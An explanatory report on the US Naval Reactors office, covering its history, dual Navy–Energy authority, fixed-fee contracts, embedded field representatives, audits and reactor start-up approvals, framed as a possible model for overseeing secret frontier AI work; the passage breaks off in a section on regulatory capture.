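# Naval Reactors as a model for overseeing secret, high-consequence technology

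## What Naval Reactors is and whom it oversees

Naval Reactors is the US government office responsible for every nuclear reactor in the Navy. It is part of both the Navy and the Department of Energy, and it oversees each reactor from the first design work to the disposal of the spent fuel decades later. Most of the technical requirements it sets are secret, so outsiders cannot read them or check whether anyone follows them. The office reports no reactor accident since its founding in 1948. This record makes it a possible model for keeping a dangerous technology safe when the public cannot see how it works.

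People concerned with artificial intelligence have taken an interest in Naval Reactors because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also keep much of their technical work secret, and a serious failure in that work could harm people far outside the company. Naval Reactors interests them as a working example of an overseer whose own engineers are stationed where the secret work is done and know enough to judge it.

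### What a naval reactor does, and what could go wrong

A naval reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. Pumps circulate water through the core in a closed, welded loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. In the steam generators, heat from this water passes through a watertight boundary and boils the water in a second loop. The steam turns the turbines that drive the propellers and supply the ship's electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generators. No step needs air, so food is the main limit on how long a submarine can stay submerged, according to *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), the Department of Energy's overview.

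A reactor is dangerous because its fission products, the fragments of split atoms, are intensely radioactive and keep giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. If the core loses its cooling water, the fuel can melt and release them. Part of the core at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania melted this way in 1979. Power can also surge faster than anyone can react. A surge in January 1961 at SL-1, a small Army reactor in Idaho, killed the three men working on it.

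All this is harder on a warship. The crew lives close to the core and depends on it for air, fresh water and propulsion, has no scientists on board to consult, and docks in populated harbors. The fuel must also survive battle, so it is designed for shock loads more than ten times the earthquake loads for reactors on land, according to *History of Naval Reactors* by the Naval Reactors Historical Association, a private group that supports the office's past and present staff. Admiral William Houston, the office's present director, called naval nuclear propulsion "an incredibly complex and unforgiving technology" in testimony to a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Admiral William Houston*, 2026).

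### From Oak Ridge to the Nautilus

In 1946 the Navy sent a handful of officers and civilians to the atomic laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors and find out whether one could drive a ship. Captain Hyman Rickover, who had run the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships during the war, soon took charge of the group. In 1947 the country had only eight reactors to learn from, three making material for weapons and five small ones for research, and none of them produced power in a form a ship could use.

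The law was a second difficulty, because Congress had given a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, sole responsibility for developing atomic energy, while the Navy designed its own ships. At the end of 1947 the Commission decided to concentrate all reactor development at its Argonne laboratory, which began a long quarrel with the Navy over who would lead. Rickover got around the division by holding a post in each organization. On August 4, 1948, the Bureau of Ships set up a nuclear power branch, which Rickover headed, and in February 1949 he also became head of the Commission's Naval Reactors Branch. One small staff could now act for the Commission on the reactor and for the Navy on the ship. This dual role still exists, although the Commission and the Bureau of Ships no longer do.

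Rickover hired two companies to try two designs. Westinghouse began work in 1949 on a reactor cooled by pressurized water, and General Electric began in 1950 on one cooled by liquid metal. A full-size prototype of the water-cooled plant started up on land in March 1953, and USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered ship, put to sea with the same design in January 1955. The second nuclear submarine, USS Seawolf, carried the liquid-metal plant. The plant ran successfully for two years, but its steam generators leaked, and its sodium coolant reacts violently with water. The Navy replaced it with a pressurized-water reactor in 1960 and has used pressurized water in every nuclear warship since, so the office has had more than sixty years to gain experience with one type of reactor.

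Naval Reactors also shaped the civilian nuclear industry. President Eisenhower gave Rickover's organization the job of developing the first full-scale nuclear power station built only to make electricity, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and most commercial stations descend from its design. *Hyman Rickover and the Birth of Nuclear Power* (Clare 2026) credits both naval propulsion and civil nuclear power largely to Rickover. If that is right, it is also a reason for caution, because an arrangement that worked under one exceptional person might not work under anyone else.

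Rickover ran the office for 33 years and retired on January 31, 1982. The next day President Reagan signed an executive order that set out in writing the office's duties and its director's place in both departments. Seven admirals have held the post since then, most recently Houston, who took over in January 2024, and the office has now run for longer without its founder than with him. Its civilian parent has changed three times and is now the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that also looks after nuclear weapons. So the arrangement does not seem to need Rickover himself, though it may still need people who came up through the organization he built. According to their Department of Energy biographies, all seven successors had commanded a nuclear submarine before they became director.

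The Navy side is changing again. In 2026 the Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which builds and maintains ships and includes Naval Reactors, began moving about 70 percent of its functions and workforce into new acquisition organizations. According to the Naval Reactors Historical Association, no public information yet explains how this will affect Naval Reactors.

### The Program today

Naval Reactors is a small office that directs the nuclear work of laboratories, shipyards, suppliers, schools and ships' crews. Together, the office and these groups form the much larger Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (the Program). Official papers often use the two names for the same thing.

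Headquarters, in Washington, holds technical authority, the power to set engineering requirements and to approve or refuse departures from them. Each technical division covers a subject, and each project office manages a project from start to finish and coordinates the divisions that work on it. A separate group handles budgets, procurement and logistics. Much of what headquarters writes is classified, meaning that the law restricts it to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Partly for this reason, much of the Program's work takes place at sites used only for that work.

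The Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the budget request for the civilian side, lists 246 full-time federal posts, of which the office filled an average of 230 in fiscal year 2025. Roughly 70 percent of the salary money goes to headquarters and the rest to the field office for the laboratories. The table has no line for the shipyards or for staff on the Navy's payroll, so the office's total staff is hard to establish but probably a good deal larger. The request is for $2.39 billion, of which only about 3 percent would pay for the federal employees who direct the work, including their training, travel and equipment.

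A few hundred people at Naval Reactors headquarters direct the nuclear work of tens of thousands. The Naval Reactors Historical Association says the headquarters staff is about a tenth of the size of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian power reactors, though the two oversee about the same number of reactors and Naval Reactors also directs research, design, training and disposal. The comparison somewhat overstates how lean the office is, because the Commission has other work too, such as licensing the use of radioactive material in medicine and industry.

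They do it partly through field offices, which are Naval Reactors offices at laboratories, shipyards and other sites. Each field office answers only to the director, not to the site's managers. The naval officers and civilian employees who work there are called field representatives. Most heads of field offices have also served at headquarters. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* page also mentions on-site representatives at each shipyard who "monitor and support" the nuclear work, but these appear to be laboratory staff rather than field representatives.

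The laboratories do the research and design. Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, near Schenectady, New York, date from the Westinghouse and General Electric contracts and employ nearly 8,000 people. Together with a prototype and training site at West Milton, New York, and a facility in Idaho that examines spent fuel, they form the Naval Nuclear Laboratory. According to the Department of Energy's *Naval Nuclear Laboratory* page, Bettis supports the Nimitz-class carriers and Seawolf-class submarines and leads on the reactor plant for the newer Ford-class carriers, while Knolls leads on the Virginia-class attack submarines and the coming Columbia-class missile submarines.

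The government owns all four sites, but a prime contractor runs them. The term also covers the firm that buys major components for Naval Reactors. The current operator is Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor. It took over in 2018, when the contracts of its predecessor, a Bechtel company, expired. NAVSEA's announcement of the change stressed stability for the workforce and continuity of the work. Fluor has since announced an extension through 2028, and *Fluor Marine Propulsion receives $1.03 billion mod for Naval Nuclear Lab work* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) reports that the company received a further $1.03 billion in June 2026. Naval Reactors can evidently replace the operator while the laboratories continue their work.

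Bechtel kept the other job, handling the design, purchase, quality control and delivery of the propulsion plant's major parts through Bechtel Plant Machinery, which has offices in Pittsburgh and Schenectady. Private manufacturers make the parts, and a heavy component takes four to eight years of machining, welding, heat treatment and testing. The usual count of suppliers is more than 800 firms, but that figure seems to come from testimony Rickover gave in 1982, and the number today may be quite different.

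Six shipyards do the heavy work on the Navy's nuclear-powered ships. Two private yards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, build all of them. Those two share the overhauls, repairs, refueling and eventual inactivation with four Navy-owned yards at Norfolk, Portsmouth, Puget Sound and Pearl Harbor. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* page puts the six yards' combined workforce at about 70,000, while the Naval Nuclear Laboratory gives a figure of about 50,000. The Department's 2025 overview, which uses data from December 2024, also gives the higher figure, so that one is probably more current. Presumably many of these people never work on a reactor. Between yard visits, support facilities at major bases and repair ships called tenders maintain the fleet.

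Naval Reactors also oversees the sailors and officers who operate the reactors. They study theory for 24 weeks at the Nuclear Power School in Charleston, South Carolina, then spend another 24 weeks learning to run a real reactor, either on a moored training ship in Charleston or at the West Milton prototype. The Charleston schools produce about 2,600 graduates a year and have a staff of 550, half of them instructors, according to SC Commerce, the state's commerce department. More than 158,000 people have qualified as operators since the first Nautilus crew began training in 1952.

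The nuclear-powered fleet has 66 submarines and 11 aircraft carriers, which together make up more than 35 percent of the Navy's major combat ships. The Department of Energy plans to support 96 reactor plants from 2028 on, including those used for training and research.

The office's responsibility continues after a ship retires. Workers remove the fuel and send it by rail to Idaho in heavy containers. The Program had made 924 of these shipments by the end of 2024. Workers then cut out the empty reactor compartment and send it by barge to the Department of Energy's Hanford site in Washington State, which has received 144 so far. The Program's own buildings are also aging, and some date from the late 1940s. Houston puts the Program's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, a significant part of which is for disused facilities it still has to demolish.

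## One office that sets requirements, approves work and inspects it

Naval Reactors writes the technical requirements for the work it oversees, approves designs and any changes to them, pays for the work, inspects it, and decides when a reactor may start. Most industries divide these powers. An electricity company, for example, chooses and pays for its own reactor, and a government regulator decides whether to license it. An office that holds all five powers can direct how the work is done, while a regulator can only judge what someone else has decided to do.

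### The five powers in practice

Much of what outsiders know about these powers comes from a study in which NASA compared its own safety methods with the Navy's (NASA, 2003). NASA began the study in August 2002, paused it when the space shuttle Columbia broke up in February 2003, and published its account of Naval Reactors that July. The account relies heavily on briefings by the office, whose head of reactor safety co-signed the factual sections, so it is better evidence of how the office intends the system to work than of how well it works.

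Headquarters engineers write one large set of specifications for the design, construction, operation and maintenance of every plant, and they revise it as experience accumulates. The safety requirements are part of these specifications, not a separate code, so anyone who builds a valve to specification must meet them too.

For a new reactor, headquarters first sets the main functional requirements, such as which pumps and valves need backups, and sends them to the Bettis and Knolls laboratories. One laboratory leads the design while the other contributes ideas and reviews the work, and Naval Reactors approves the result. A laboratory can recommend later changes, but headquarters has to approve them in writing.

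The office also chooses and pays the prime contractors. It ran the 2018 competition for the laboratories itself, and the winning contracts would be worth about $30 billion over ten years if it used every option, according to Seapower's *Naval Reactors Awards Naval Nuclear Laboratory Contracts to Fluor Marine Propulsion*. It has less financial control over the private shipyards, because another part of the Navy buys the ships.

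Field offices inspect the work from day to day, and every two years about 20 senior people from headquarters audit each shipyard and training site. The engineer responsible for a requirement normally joins the audit and sees firsthand whether people can follow it. At the 30 to 35 most critical suppliers, the inspectors belong to a Defense Department contracting agency but take technical direction from Naval Reactors.

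Naval Reactors' last power is to decide whether a new plant may start. The plant goes through seven phases of testing, beginning with a visual check of the installation. A group with members from the shipyard, the field office, the crew and the design laboratory must unanimously approve the test documents on site. Before the reactor first goes critical (sustains its own chain reaction), a headquarters team examines the crew's knowledge and the director personally authorizes the start. The director also supervises the first trial at sea.

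Each power makes the others easier to use. An engineer who doubts a weld does not have to persuade a company to replace it at its own expense, because the government is paying. A shipyard cannot avoid a requirement it disputes by waiting, because the reactor will not start without the office's consent.

### Where the authority comes from

The legal basis is Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan issued in 1982. As reprinted in the U.S. Code, the order requires the same person to head both sides of the Program. In the Department of Energy, the director has "direct supervision" of the two laboratories, the facility that examines spent fuel, and the prototype reactors. In the Navy, the director supervises all technical aspects of nuclear propulsion. On both sides, the job includes prescribing and enforcing safety standards for workers and the public, as well as procurement, budgets, security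 and public information. The order does not mention permission to start a reactor, but authority over testing, certification and operating practices seems to cover it.

Several provisions of the order protect the director from pressure. The director must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and the President must approve the appointment. The term is eight years, which NASA called the longest chartered tenure in the military. The Secretary of the Navy and the Secretary of Energy can end it early only if both agree, so a Navy secretary who is angry about a delayed ship cannot remove the director alone, although both secretaries work for the same president. Directors can also leave before their term ends. Admiral John Richardson left in 2015 after about three years to become Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, according to *History of Naval Reactors*.

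The director reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, and also to the Secretary of Energy through the National Nuclear Security Administration, where the director is a deputy administrator. The order also guarantees direct access to both secretaries on naval nuclear matters. If one department dismisses a safety concern, the director can take it to the other.

Any later president can normally revoke an executive order, but in 1984 Congress passed a law keeping this one in force "until changed by law." When Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration in 1999, it repeated the protection and gave the new deputy administrator every function the order lists. That provision is section 2406 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*.

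On December 18, 2025, Congress repealed the 1984 provision, section 2511 of Title 50, and restated it as section 6102 of Title 10, which covers the armed forces. The operative sentence did not change, and many documents still cite the old section. The law may limit what the 2026 reorganization of NAVSEA can do to Naval Reactors. The order requires the Secretary of the Navy to assign these responsibilities to the director, so giving them to one of the new acquisition organizations would probably take an act of Congress.

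Naval reactors also need no civilian license. The U.S. Code's *Restriction on licensing requirement for certain defense activities and facilities* (2025) exempts the laboratories and land-based reactors by barring federal spending on Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensing of the Department of Energy's defense facilities. Congress moved this provision to Title 10 in the same 2025 law. The ships are exempt under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act, which requires no license for reactors that the Defense Department acquires or uses for military purposes. The Commission reviews new naval designs but does not license them.

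### A fixed fee and no bonuses

The way Naval Reactors pays its contractors also affects safety. In 2003 all three prime contracts were cost-plus-fixed-fee, with no incentive or bonus awards, which means the government reimburses the company's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed in advance. If a job has an estimated cost of $100 million and a fee of $3 million, and the company spends another $10 million redoing work that its engineers do not trust, it recovers the full $110 million and still earns $3 million. Under a fixed-price contract the company would pay the extra $10 million itself, and under a contract with a bonus for finishing on time it might lose the bonus. Either arrangement would give managers a reason to accept the doubtful work.

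The disadvantage is that the company also gains little by saving money, so the buyer needs its own engineers to tell necessary expenses from wasteful ones. Admiral Frank Bowman, then the director, made a similar point to Congress after the Columbia accident. He said that technical expertise inside the government makes it a "highly informed and demanding customer" (*Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, 2003). The companies that make key components typically had fixed-price contracts in 2003, so they had a stronger motive to cut corners, and inspecting their work presumably mattered more.

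The current laboratory contracts still use a fixed fee. The Department of Energy's *Solicitation, Offer and Award*, its 2018 contract with Fluor, sets the fee each year and rules out any adjustment for the difference between estimated and actual costs. The fee is half what the formula would otherwise produce, because of a discount that was apparently part of Fluor's bid. GovConWire describes the Navy's options for fiscal year 2026 as cost-plus-fixed-fee, and ExchangeMonitor describes the June 2026 addition the same way.

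A contractor on a fixed fee still has financial incentives. The Department of Energy contract lists a standard clause on conditional payment of fee among its special requirements. In its usual form, this clause lets the government cut a contractor's fee after a serious safety or security failure. The larger incentive is probably renewal. The five-year extension that Fluor won in 2023 was worth an estimated $8.5 billion, and the office that inspects the work also decides whether to renew the contract.

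### Two other ways to divide the powers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets safety requirements for civilian power reactors, licenses them, inspects them and can order one to shut down, but it does not own any. The company that owns a reactor chooses the design and hires the staff, and the Commission must justify any expensive safety improvement to the company that would pay for it. An advantage of this separation is that the Commission has no ships to deliver and no reactor project of its own to defend.

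The Navy oversees the rest of the submarine differently. It created the SUBSAFE program after USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and let it recover from flooding. The Navy's chief engineer for ships holds technical authority, and the officer in that post described the program to Congress in 2003 (Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*). A program manager, who is responsible for cost and schedule, can choose only among options that the technical authority has found acceptable. If the two disagree, the dispute goes to an official above them both. A third group checks that the work complies.

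The table shows how the arrangements compared in 2003, including that of the Space Shuttle program, which NASA was trying to improve.

| | Sets technical requirements | Controls cost and schedule | Checks compliance | Settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Technical sections at headquarters | Project officers in the same office | Headquarters auditors and field offices | The director |
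| SUBSAFE | The Navy's chief engineer for ships | Program managers | A separate submarine safety division | Officials above both sides |
| Space Shuttle | The program manager | The program manager | NASA safety offices | The program manager, with appeals to higher managers |
| Civilian power | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for safety | The power company | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The Commission, then the courts |

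Every nuclear submarine falls under both of the Navy's arrangements, one for its reactor and the other for its hull. Both have good records, and the Navy has never lost a submarine that SUBSAFE had certified. This makes it hard to argue that safety requires either putting all the powers in one office or separating them.

### Why the Shuttle program had different results

NASA found that Naval Reactors was organized more like the Shuttle program than like SUBSAFE. In both, the people who set technical requirements and the people who managed projects worked in the same chain of command, where most disputes were settled. Yet the Shuttle program had lost two crews, Challenger's in 1986 and Columbia's in 2003, while Naval Reactors reported no reactor accident.

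Foam from Columbia's fuel tank struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and the damaged wing failed during reentry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's culture and structure as much as the foam. Managers had come to treat foam strikes as acceptable because earlier ones had not caused a disaster, and safety staff had not objected. The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set standards, be the only body able to grant exceptions to them, and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

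That is much closer to SUBSAFE than to Naval Reactors, although the Board had studied both as successful examples. According to the historical association's page on the *2003 Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, the Board's executive secretary had worked at Naval Reactors headquarters from 1969 to 2002, and five people on its analysis staff also came from the Program. Even so, the Board did not simply advise NASA to copy Naval Reactors.

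One explanation for the different results is that the two organizations were less alike than they appeared. In the Shuttle program, the manager made the final decision on technical questions and could trade safety margin against cost and schedule. The directors of engineering and safety could advise and appeal but not veto. At Naval Reactors, the head of the relevant technical section takes the lead and consults the project officer, and any disagreement goes to the director. Bowman said that engineers always work out which answers are technically acceptable before anyone asks which of them fits the budget and schedule. SUBSAFE's rule for program managers requires the same order. This order may matter more than whether the engineers and managers belong to the same office.

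Naval Reactors tries to write requirements that people can meet, and it allows very few exceptions. NASA set goals that it knew some designs would miss, and the program manager signed a waiver for each miss. The waivers were supposed to trigger a careful study of the remaining risk, but people stop seeing a new waiver as a warning when waivers are routine.

A third difference is expertise. Naval Reactors had about 380 people at headquarters in 2003, 300 of them engineers. NASA, by contrast, gave most of the Shuttle's operations to a single contractor in 1996. The contractor took over much of the "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA kept what it called "insight" through reviews and statistics. The Board found that this had eroded NASA's engineering ability and that the government had given up tens of thousands of required inspections.

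But the technology itself may explain much of Naval Reactors' safety record. NASA noted that naval reactors have large safety margins and give operators a long time to respond, so a fault is unlikely to lead quickly to major damage. A fault on the Shuttle could destroy it within minutes. Naval Reactors also had more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation to learn from, while Columbia's last flight was only the Shuttle program's 113th. The office is partly responsible for the reactors' margins, because it requires them. Still, these cases don't show how the Naval Reactors structure would have performed with the Shuttle's thin margins. A submarine crew has little time to respond to flooding, so SUBSAFE is probably the better precedent for a technology that fails quickly.

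An organization's account of its own safety culture may also be unreliable. NASA told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem, but the Board found that this was not true in practice. Naval Reactors makes similar claims about itself, and outsiders have had fewer chances to test them.

### Promoting and policing the same technology

Congress has already rejected this combination once, for civilian nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. Critics came to believe that the Commission's work as a promoter was weakening its work as a regulator. Hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973 strengthened their case, because some experts from the Commission's own laboratories doubted its safety rules. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the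 Commission. Its regulatory work went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of the rest went to an energy research agency, including Naval Reactors, which continued to both develop naval reactors and regulate their safety.

Naval Reactors has a conflict of interest. Its mission, according to NNSA's *Powering the Nuclear Navy*, is to provide "militarily effective" propulsion plants and to ensure that they are safe. The director reports to an admiral who needs ships at sea. The director also defends the Program's budget and controls what the public hears about it. An office in that position could justify small concessions on safety for years before anyone outside noticed.

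Defenders of the arrangement can cite Bowman's testimony that safety at Naval Reactors is the responsibility of everyone at every level, not of a separate safety department that tries to oversee everybody else. Bowman also quoted Rickover's view that unless you can point to the one person responsible when something goes wrong, no one was ever really responsible. When one office sets requirements, approves work and inspects it, its director cannot blame a regulator for missing a fault or a contractor for hiding it.

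The further reviewers are from a project, the less they tend to know about it, a problem NASA called the independence dilemma. Auditors from Congress are very independent but rarely know the details of a reactor, and the designers, who do know them, are not independent. NASA considered a reviewer with both qualities desirable but hard to get. NASA itself failed to fully separate safety reviewers from the programs they checked. After the Challenger accident it created a headquarters safety office, but safety offices at its field centers still got most of their money from those programs.

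Naval Reactors has a strong reason to be careful, because a single accident could close foreign ports to its ships and end the program. But this is a weaker reply, because the Atomic Energy Commission and NASA also had a great deal to lose from an accident.

Naval Reactors has a milder conflict of interest than the one Congress ended at the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Commission wanted private companies to buy reactors, and each strict rule made a reactor more expensive and a sale less likely. Naval Reactors does not sell reactors. Strict rules can require more time and money, but Bowman told Congress that the office asks for more of either when it needs it. Some conflict remains because the office still has to deliver reactors on schedule and within its budget.

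Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia board, said in remarks SpaceNews reported in 2003 that NASA should not have to rely on top managers to step in and rescue a bad decision when such pressures build. Naval Reactors partly addresses this concern because unresolved technical disputes routinely go to the director. It also has a reactor safety section with no hardware or budget to defend. But that section has no special veto, and when it disagrees with the others, the decision falls to the director, who is also responsible for delivering the reactors.

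## What the on-site representatives do

Naval Reactors has field offices at its sites so that some of the people who watch the work answer to its director instead of the shipyard. Otherwise, everyone who knows about a welder's mistake on the night shift might work for the shipyard, and the problem might never reach headquarters, where the director could settle a dispute over it.

This is a form of embedded oversight, which has four features. The overseer's staff work at the site permanently. They can watch the work and inspect records without asking permission. They report to someone outside the site, so its managers cannot filter what they report. They can at least require corrections and, if there is danger, stop the work. If any one of these features is missing, the others lose much of their value. For example, an inspector who sees everything but reports to the site's manager is effectively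 working for that manager.

The closest equivalent to Naval Reactors' field representatives are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors, who work full time at civilian power stations. They too have free access and report to an outside agency, but they check a company's plant against its license, and the Commission, rather than the inspector on site, would order a shutdown. Bank regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks, often with desks in the bank's offices. These examiners mostly review records and controls, and they rarely need to stop anything within minutes. The Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify on its behalf that an aircraft meets its rules. These employees know the work well, but the manufacturer pays them, so their independence depends partly on how it treats them.

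### How many there are

NASA counted about 240 people in the field offices in 2003. About 70 worked at each of the two laboratories, which together employed about 5,500 people, or roughly one representative for every 39 employees. Each shipyard had 6 to 20 representatives, mostly naval officers who had once operated naval reactors as enlisted sailors.

Coverage at the shipyards was much thinner. Of the 240, 140 were at the laboratories, which left only about 100 for the six shipyards, the training sites and the other contractors. Even if all 100 worked at the yards, each would have 500 workers to watch, based on the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's count of the yards' workforce, the lower of the two official figures. Many of those workers never touch a reactor plant, though, and the laboratory offices also administer the operating contract.

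The 2003 figures are probably out of date. Naval Reactors' annual *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) puts the laboratory workforce at over 8,000. The Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal year 2027 implies that the field office for the laboratories has only about 70 civilian employees, or one for every 115 laboratory employees, if they earn as much on average as headquarters staff. This estimate excludes anyone on the Navy's payroll, whereas the older count may have included such people, so it is hard to tell how far coverage has fallen.

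At a shipyard, Naval Reactors is responsible for work on the reactor plant and for radiation safety, while other parts of the Navy handle ordinary workplace hazards such as falls. At the laboratories, Naval Reactors is responsible for ordinary hazards too, and Mueller and colleagues note that each field office has people assigned to them.

### Watching, reporting and stopping work

Field representatives often watch the work without notice, on any of the three daily shifts. GAO (1991), the auditing agency of Congress, described the routine at Knolls, which then ran several training reactors. Representatives visited two of the reactors each week for three hours at a time. Once a quarter they stayed for 36 hours straight and concentrated on one subject, such as maintenance or training. That covered every shift and several handovers, and few crews could stay on their best behavior throughout.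 Document reviews were a small exception to the rule of access without asking. Representatives gave half a day's notice so that the site could gather the records, which also gave it a little time to tidy them.

A representative who sees a problem raises it with the site's managers right away. If an operation is unsafe, the representative can halt it on the spot, a power called stop-work authority. Most faults are less urgent, and the representative records these in a deficiency report. The responsible manager then has one week to reply with a plan to correct the fault.

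Formal audits require more of the field office, which must approve the site's plan for fixing what the audit finds and then check that the site carries it out. Suppose an audit finds a radiation detector in use after its calibration has expired. The site might propose to recalibrate it. The field office could reject that plan as too narrow if nobody has worked out why the technicians missed the date or whether other detectors are overdue. To judge such a plan, representatives have to understand the work nearly as well as the people doing it. Representatives who approve a plan also share some of the blame if it fails.

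Stopping work is easier when nobody at the site loses money by it. That is usually the case at the laboratories, because they work under a fixed-fee contract. A shipyard may have more to lose, so a delay there can lead to an argument over who should pay. The Congressional Research Service's *General Dynamics Corp* (1985) describes one such argument at Electric Boat, which General Dynamics owns. In March 1981 the head of NAVSEA told a congressional subcommittee that faulty welds and inferior steel had significantly delayed the yard's submarines. Electric Boat's general manager, Takis Veliotis, answered that Navy designers and inspectors were partly to blame. Neither man is reported to have singled out the reactor plants or the field representatives, but a representative who holds up a ship could expect a similar complaint. The Navy's inspectors also evidently had not prevented the bad welds.

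The representatives also send what they learn straight to the director. The head of each field office talks privately with the director at least every two weeks, and the heads and their technical assistants write letters on the same schedule. The general managers of the prime contractors do the same, and many of the managers just below them write every four weeks. Everyone who writes must also discuss the subject with the headquarters engineers responsible for it. The director can therefore compare the contractor's account of two weeks at a laboratory with the field office's, so a general manager who leaves out an embarrassing failure has to assume that the field office will mention it.

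According to GAO, the field offices at the two laboratories together performed 919 formal audits of environmental, health and safety work from January 1988 to December 1990, a little over one per working day. The Knolls office also made daily inspections. Headquarters teams conducted another 28 audits of the two laboratories in almost the same period.

These totals measure effort, not results. The auditors from Congress also read the formal audit reports from the first two and a half years, and every one listed deficiencies. Nearly all were minor, and according to the paperwork, the sites corrected them soon afterward. Strict audits of a well-run site would produce this pattern, but so would audits that covered only faults that are easy to find. The contractors said the attention to small faults was meant to prevent large ones. A list of radiological findings at the Idaho site for one month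 of 1989 had 199 entries.

Field offices also help supervise the Defense Department inspectors at critical suppliers, and one office periodically audits the inspectors' performance.

### How headquarters grades a site's view of itself

A field office cannot watch everything thousands of people do, so Naval Reactors also requires each site to look for its own faults. For a headquarters evaluation, the site writes a self-assessment that identifies where it falls short of the requirements. The field office reviews this and writes its own assessment of the site's performance. The visiting team then compares both with what it finds, and sorts its findings into major and minor. The site must document how it resolved each minor finding, but a major finding stays open until headquarters formally closes it.

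The team also judges the site's self-assessment. If the site missed a problem, the evaluators criticize it for that and examine whether its managers can judge their own work. If two shipyards have the same gap in their training records, one might report the gap with a plan to close it, while the other reports that its training is in order and the evaluators find the gap. The second yard gets a bad mark for its management as well as its records.

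A site that knows about a weakness therefore usually does better by admitting it, but only if the evaluators are good at finding what sites leave out. A site could also fill its self-assessment with harmless faults to look candid. The field office is the best protection against both omissions and padding, since its staff have seen the site on ordinary days.

Headquarters visits shipyards and training sites every two years to review training, quality assurance, environmental protection, emergency plans and physical security. At the end of each visit, the director presents the findings to the site. Headquarters checks radiological controls at least once a year.

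Electric Boat's director of radiological controls told the company's employees about one of these visits (Spadafora, 2018). From June 4 to 8, 2018, specialists from headquarters and the local field office inspected work sites, watched jobs in progress and interviewed employees. They criticized weak areas but judged the yard's nuclear work satisfactory and extended its authorization to do that work. A yard that failed could presumably lose its authorization, but that threat is limited because only two yards build nuclear-powered ships and the Navy needs both.

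Ships at sea have no field office, so a board of four to seven people, including one or two former commanding officers, examines each ship every year. The board usually spends two or three days with the crew. It gives written examinations to the whole engineering department, reviews the department's records, interviews some of the crew and watches drills for plant emergencies. It then reports to the ship's superiors and to Naval Reactors. Between examinations, the captain writes to the director every three months, or monthly during maintenance.

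### Bringing a reactor to first criticality

The field office does its different jobs together just before a reactor starts for the first time, such as when a shipyard has just finished installing the reactor plant in a new submarine.

Either the lead design laboratory or the shipyard drafts each test procedure, the other reviews it, and Naval Reactors approves it. Three months before a test, the shipyard prepares a version for use on board. If the shipyard wants to change the procedure, it has to ask the laboratory, which either rejects the change or sends it to Naval Reactors. This keeps the shipyard from rewriting a test it is having trouble passing.

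The joint test group must agree unanimously on the test documents, and it also reviews the results. The shipyard's chief test engineer chairs the group, and every member must be qualified on the plant. Any member can block a test document, so the shipyard cannot outvote the field representative, the crew's officer or the laboratory's engineer. The people these organizations assign to monitor the plant can also stop an operation at any time if it looks unsafe.

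Testing starts with a visual check that includes details as small as the pipe hangers and the locking devices on bolts. The fluid systems then run at low temperature and pressure and later at higher levels, with tests of the safety devices as the temperature rises. Only the ship's crew operates the plant. A shift test engineer from the yard directs each test together with the crew's engineering officer of the watch. If a reading is abnormal, that officer must promptly put the plant in a safe condition and tell the test engineer.

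Before the reactor can go critical, the shipyard draws up a list of prerequisites, and the joint test group approves it. Naval Reactors also traces selected critical components through their records, checking who installed each part, who inspected the work, whether those people had the right training, and where the metal came from.

Suppose these checks turn up a valve with no record of its final inspection. The yard can find the record, repeat the inspection, or ask to proceed with the item unresolved. If the field representative thinks the valve is too important for that, the group cannot approve the list, and the question presumably goes to headquarters. The yard's managers cannot make the decision on their own, even if they are losing days of work.

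Headquarters then examines the crew, after which the director must personally give permission to take the reactor critical. The field office cannot give this permission, even if it is satisfied with the work. Once the reactor is critical, the testers measure how the core and coolant behave and compare the results with limits engineers set in advance. They then test the plant at various power levels and survey the radiation shielding before the ship goes to sea.

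A refueled reactor goes through a similar process, with extra checks because workers have taken apart and rebuilt so much of the plant. The written instructions for each job mark which steps an inspector must check and which a radiological technician must carry out. After the prerequisite review and the crew examination, inspectors check the ship zone by zone for any damage since the earlier checks. Senior shipyard managers, the head of the field office and the ship's captain must then walk through the plant before a major test can begin.

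These checks are less independent of one another than they appear. Naval Reactors employs the field representative, pays for the laboratory and oversees the crew's training. Of the four organizations in the joint test group, only a private shipyard is clearly outside its control. Requiring all four to agree protects well against a shipyard rushing the work, but probably less well against pressure from headquarters or a mistake in the approved design that all four take for granted.

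### Whether a site can win over its overseers

Capture occurs when an overseer gradually comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, and it can happen without bribery. A representative who has worked beside the same managers for ten years may come to trust their explanations, dislike embarrassing them, or hope to work for them one day.

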